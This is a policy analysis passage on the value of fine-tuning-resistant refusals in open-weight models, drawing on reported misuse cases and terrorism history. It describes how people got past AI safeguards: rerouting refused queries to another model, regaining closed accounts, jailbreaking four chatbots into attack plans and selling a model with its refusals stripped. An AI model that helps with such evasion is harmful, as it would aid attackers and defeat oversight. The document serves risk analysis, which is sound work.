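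If someone stole a model's weights, the provider's filters and account checks would no longer apply, but the model would still have its refusals. Developers of hosted models therefore have a reason to make refusals durable even if they never intend to publish the weights. Durable refusals would matter most if a criminal group bought the weights or received a leaked copy. A state program able to steal a closely guarded model could probably also remove its refusals.

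### How much delay a capable attacker would notice

These incidents could mean that capable attackers have so many options that durable refusals are irrelevant to them. They could also mean that attackers keep using hosted models for their quality and convenience, and would rather tolerate refusals and the risk of exposure than set up a model of their own. In that case, making it harder to set up their own model might still slow them down.

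The behaviour of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, supports the second view. Its researchers tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic reports that stronger safeguards hampered the attempt until Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Safeguards made a well-funded organization with expert staff change its plans, though it soon found a substitute.

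A biology case suggests that friction can also leave someone with worse help. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic says its filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which provided mainly clerical help. The researcher had laboratory expertise and apparently had access to virus samples, but settled for these weaker models instead of removing the refusals from a strong open-weight one. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher intended harm.

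This researcher may not have known how to fine-tune a model, or may not have thought it worth the trouble. A state's total resources are a poor guide to what each person working for it can do. Its military may employ excellent machine-learning engineers who never meet its virologists. Durable refusals could slow down such scientists until a colleague gives them a model with its refusals removed or they find another model that will help.

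Middlemen can supply that help quickly. Another biology platform served dozens of researchers, some with military connections, in countries where Anthropic does not operate. Its developer added a feature that automatically sent a competitor's model any questions Claude would refuse. After Anthropic closed the platform's accounts in May 2026, the developer regained access within days. The researchers needed no technical skill because the developer got around the refusals and the account closures for them.

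All this friction involved hosted models, where it keeps recurring. Durable refusals mostly delay a group once per model. RAND's definitions of attackers help show how long a delay a group would notice. RAND describes a crime syndicate's operation as ten people working for several months, or about 40 months of labour if it lasts four months. A standard state operation has 100 people working for a year, or 1,200 months.

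| Specialist labour needed to remove the refusals | Share of the syndicate's labour | Share of the state operation's labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 month | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 60% | 2% |

A month's work would be a nuisance to the syndicate but would barely affect the state operation, since even two years of specialist labour would take up only 2% of it. The syndicate's main difficulty might be finding the specialist, and if it had to hire an outsider, he might talk to the police.

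The delay would recur if attackers wanted each new leading model. Suppose the best open-weight model changes every two months and each one has refusals that take a month to remove. Keeping up would take one specialist six months a year, or 0.5% of the state operation's total labour. The attackers would also be using the older model half the time, which might matter if defenders are fixing software flaws with the newest models. It would matter much less to a weapons program that plans years ahead.

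These delays matter only if attackers want the protected model enough to work on removing its refusals. They now have little reason to, because they can talk hosted models into helping, steal other people's accounts, or download Chinese models that rarely refuse hacking tasks. Durable refusals would slow capable criminals significantly only if providers closed off most of the hosted access and all the best open-weight models were protected. State programs would lose some time too, but a delay of a few weeks or months would rarely stop them from going ahead.

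## Records of terrorist plots and past weapons attempts

Criminals and government hackers mostly want money or information, but a few people want to kill as many strangers as they can, and most of them have no special training. If a model could make a few of these people much more dangerous, refusals that resist fine-tuning might save many lives even if they didn't slow any competent criminal group. Recent plots show how violent people use AI now, and older attempts at chemical and biological weapons show what obstacles such people faced without it.

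### Seventy linked deaths

The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tracks attacks and plots in which AI helped with the planning. By July 2026 its tracker held more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and killed more than 70 people in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that the tracker also covers violent extremism and mass violence.

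A death linked to AI in this way is not necessarily a death that AI caused. The attacker used a model at some point, but he might have killed the same people without it. Suppose a bomb plot would have had a 70% chance of success without a model and has an 80% chance with one. If it succeeds and kills 12 people, the tracker gains 12 deaths. The share that the model's help accounts for, on average, is

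(0.8 − 0.7) / 0.8 = 1/8

or one and a half deaths. If the model told the attacker only what he would have found anyway, the share is zero.

The tracker probably also misses many cases. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. So AI could have been involved in well over 30 plots while its help caused well under 70 deaths.

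### What the plotters used

In January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Green Beret, shot himself and blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives, the speed of bullets and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Futurism's *Cybertruck Bomber Used ChatGPT to Plan His Attack* says it is unclear whether ChatGPT told him anything illicit. Some of his questions had harmless answers that any search engine could supply, and he had military training.

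Four months later, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that he had researched explosives with an AI program that officials did not name. The authorities also accused a suspected accomplice of helping to provide large amounts of chemicals. If so, that help may have mattered more than the program, which could not supply chemicals.

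The deadliest of these cases was a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism, quoted in The National, described a cell aligned with al-Qaida whose engineer had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT and YouTube.

The most organized terrorist use of AI comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram's two factions. The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and design explosive devices. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the factions had AI teams of five to 20 people, and that one received paid subscriptions and advice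 on getting past restrictions. The Islamic State group has taught such techniques since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

| Case | Model | Whether it refused | Other help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT (hosted) | Unclear | Army training, search engines |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | An unnamed chat program | Not reported | A suspected accomplice with chemicals |
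| New Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT (hosted) | Not reported | YouTube, an engineer in the cell |
| Boko Haram | Six mainstream chatbots | Members got past some safeguards | Experienced commanders, foreign trainers, the internet |

Nobody knows for certain what these attackers would have done without AI, but all of them had other help. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told AFP that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new to the Nigerian fighters. Her evidence is former members' recollections, which cannot show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

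The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* describes an attack that would have been very hard for any refusal to prevent. A trench had stopped fighters on motorcycles from reaching a military base, so they gave a chatbot details of their motorcycles and the distance, and asked how to jump the trench. A stunt rider could have asked the same question. According to the article, the riders practised, sometimes fatally, and then mounted a successful attack.

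None of these cases involves a model known to have had its refusals removed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Tech Against Terrorism's report on its second set of tests, in October 2026, found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used models, apart from one extremist chatbot. That finding presumably refers to models with their refusals removed, since Tech Against Terrorism's own tracker includes plots that involved ChatGPT.

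The absence of stripped models is stronger evidence that they weren't used in these cases than it is in hacking cases. Hackers may never be caught, but bombers usually die or are arrested, and investigators then search their phones and computers, where a stripped model would be a large file. Investigators could still miss the file or not mention it publicly, and 30 cases is a small sample.

The exception is a self-described Nazi who removed a model's refusals and sold access to it as a chatbot. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins and cost $14.88, a price that contains two neo-Nazi code numbers. The seller had an extremist motive and enough skill to supply others. Durable refusals in the original model might have stopped him, unless he could use a copy whose refusals someone else had already removed. There is no report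 that any of his customers planned an attack.

The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists online, reported that a member of a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a building. Puresource News repeated the report. This evidence is weaker because the user may have been boasting, and "uncensored" could mean either a model with its refusals removed or a hosted service.

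### Asking models for help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, published in July 2026, tested how readily models would help a would-be terrorist. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each question got one answer, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The testers worded the same requests in three ways, with a harmful purpose, no stated purpose, or a benign purpose such as research.

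About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would return. The models complied with 17% of requests when users stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they claimed to be researchers. Two models in the sample whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

A terrorist who announces his intentions would therefore gain a lot from a stripped model, but one who lies would gain much less. He can also ask several models. If each of five models independently had a 42% chance of complying, the chance that at least one would help is

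1 − 0.58⁵ ≈ 93%

The true figure is probably lower, because models tend to refuse the same requests. For example, they refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security and planning with AI agents. Refusals are most reliable on the subjects developers expect people to ask about, and removing refusals makes the most difference on those subjects.

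In the October tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety with its refusals and about 3 with them removed. CBS News notes that the score reflects whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. A small model from 2024 may agree to help with a weapon and then give bad advice.

Someone planning a conventional attack may not even need a model whose refusals have been removed. In spring 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that they got past the safeguards of all four and had viable attack plans in under 12 hours. A bomb squad commander judged that the two bomb designs would work.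 The investigators did not build anything, so the test does not show whether a novice could have followed the plans without hurting himself or attracting attention.

Durable refusals in open-weight models would currently protect very few people from bombs of this kind. An attacker can persuade a hosted model to help or, according to experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks*, find the information fairly easily elsewhere on the internet.

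### The preference for simple methods

Sceptics think terrorists rarely want sophisticated help. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the organization, while a vehicle or a gun reliably causes fear. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* counts 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025, including foiled and failed ones. Lone actors or small groups were behind most of the attacks and plots and used simple methods.

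Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) make the most careful case for this view in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* They draw on two earlier lists of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, which include being cheap, easy to get, simple, reliable and adaptable. The Provisional IRA, for instance, made heavy use of a cheap timer sold to remind motorists about their parking meters. Glazzard and colleagues conclude that language models make propaganda and research more efficient, but that there is little evidence of a real change in what terrorists can do. They also cite the historian Thomas Hegghammer, who observes that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI because they have no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews suggest that Hegghammer is wrong about at least one large group.

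Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its refusals and run on private hardware is close to an ideal terrorist tool by the sceptics' own criteria, because it is cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect. It needs no account, leaves no records with a provider, and nobody can withdraw it.

His description fits a small model on a laptop much better than one the size of Kimi K3. He acknowledges the hardware problem but expects someone to offer a leading model with its refusals removed as a service. Users would then need accounts again, and the provider would have records.

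Hadley also blurs the difference between a tool that is easy to use and an attack that is easy to carry out. A model stripped of its refusals may be as easy to use as a parking timer, but that does not make a biological weapon easy to build. If terrorists mostly use the model to plan attacks with cars and knives, it adds little, because those methods already work. The model would matter much more if it made a difficult weapon simple enough to fit their preferences.

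Hadley also worries about help that has nothing to do with weapons. A person drifting towards violence might spend months talking to a chatbot that encourages him, settles his doubts and takes his plans seriously. Hadley thinks these small nudges could add up. Refusals would rarely interrupt such conversations, because they often contain no obviously harmful request.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other private group to having both the desire and the means to commit mass killing. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

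Aum had trained people and money, including about $69 million (in 2026 dollars) for sarin alone. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a graduate degree in chemistry, led the work on nerve agents, and Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, led the work on biological weapons. The cult bought equipment through companies it controlled and built a factory meant to make sarin by the tonne.

Aum still failed at most of what it tried. Its sarin factory leaked and never reached full production. The sarin used on the subway was impure, and the attackers spread it crudely, which probably saved many lives. The biological program was less successful, with no confirmed deaths from repeated attempts to use botulinum toxin and anthrax. The anthrax Aum sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines.

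By Zhang's figure, Aum spent more than $3 million for each person its sarin attacks killed, far more than the total cost of most European plots. Terrorists who compare these costs have good reason to choose a simpler weapon.

If Aum had owned an open-weight model, an ordinary refusal would hardly have delayed it, and the cost of removing a durable one would not have stopped it. The $20,000 assumed earlier for removing durable refusals is about 0.03% of what the sarin program cost, and even $1 million would be less than 2%. The cult also ran a computer business, so it could probably have found a member to do the work or someone to hire.

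Aum's main obstacle was laboratory and production work. A model might have helped with this, since UK AISI found that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. An adviser with broad knowledge might have noticed that the group's anthrax strain was harmless. But a model can't repair a leaking factory, and Aum's scientists might not have asked it the right questions. Aum's history suggests that a model stripped of its refusals could make a rich, skilled group more dangerous, and that durable refusals would not prevent this.

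### Other attempts at such weapons

Al-Qaida also had the motive and money. Glazzard and colleagues say it invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and developed potentially viable chemical devices, but it has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. They attribute the rarity of attacks with such weapons largely to the difficulty of making and using them.

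Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh carried out a much simpler biological attack in Oregon in 1984. They contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to keep voters at home during a local election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. The group had a medical laboratory and enough skill to grow a common bacterium, but they had chosen one that rarely kills.

An expert probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, material and laboratory he needed, and would have had little use for a model.

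These attempts are too few and too different from one another to support firm conclusions. None involved the kind of person durable refusals are meant to stop, someone who wanted to kill thousands and lacked the expertise but had a capable adviser. Amateurs had no access to such an adviser until very recently. Past failures can show that the work was hard for experts, but not how hard it will be for a novice with a much better model.

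### Motive without skill

Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that mass-casualty attacks have been limited more by extremists' capability than by their motivation. Carrying out such an attack takes specialist knowledge.

An invented example shows why this could make unskilled people important. Suppose that, in a population of 100 million adults, one in a million wants to kill indiscriminately and one in 10,000 could make a weapon capable of killing thousands. That gives 100 people with the motive and 10,000 with the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

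100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.01

If a model made one adult in 100 capable of the same thing, the expected number would rise to one, without any change in people's motives or in how dangerous experts are. A refusal that kept the model's help from unskilled people would remove almost all the added danger, even if every expert could bypass it.

This result assumes that the model makes a hundred times as many people capable. The central estimate from the laboratory trial with novices was about 1.4 times, which would raise the expected number only from 0.01 to 0.014. In July 2025, Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, likewise expected incremental gains, which he thought would matter more to lone attackers than to organized groups. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that he also thought biological or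 chemical agents would still require expertise and access to a laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Motive and skill are somewhat related. Someone determined enough can study for years or recruit people who already have the skill, as Aum did. But many people disciplined enough to complete a microbiology degree have a career and a family to lose, which gives them a reason not to attack. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

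States with weapons programs, by contrast, have the skill but usually want something that indiscriminate killing would not achieve. A government that releases a contagious disease may infect its own population, and one that kills thousands of foreigners invites retaliation. Even so, international investigators held Syria's government responsible for a sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Durable refusals would not have prevented that attack, but a state's ability to defeat them is weak evidence about their value against people with different aims.

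The sceptics' claim that unskilled attackers pose little risk is therefore a reasonable description of the past, but it is much less certain as a forecast. It is also more accurate for the typical attacker than for the worst one. Broekaert and Clarke studied the Islamic State group's use of technology and found that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning.

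Even a modest obstacle might stop some of these people. Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* suggests that the effort of preparing an attack has deterred at least some violent extremists. Others would attack with a knife or a car instead, which would still be terrible but would kill far fewer people than a successful biological weapon could.

The historical record is too short to tell how many lives such an obstacle would save. No private group or individual is known to have killed 100 people with a biological weapon in the 31 years since the Tokyo attack. If such attacks happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 36%. The record can therefore rule out frequent attacks, but not an average of one per generation.

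It would be equally hard to tell from the record whether durable refusals work. Suppose they halved the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, from 0.2% to 0.1%. They would save ten lives a year on average, but the chance of going 31 years without such an attack would rise only from about 94% to about 97%.
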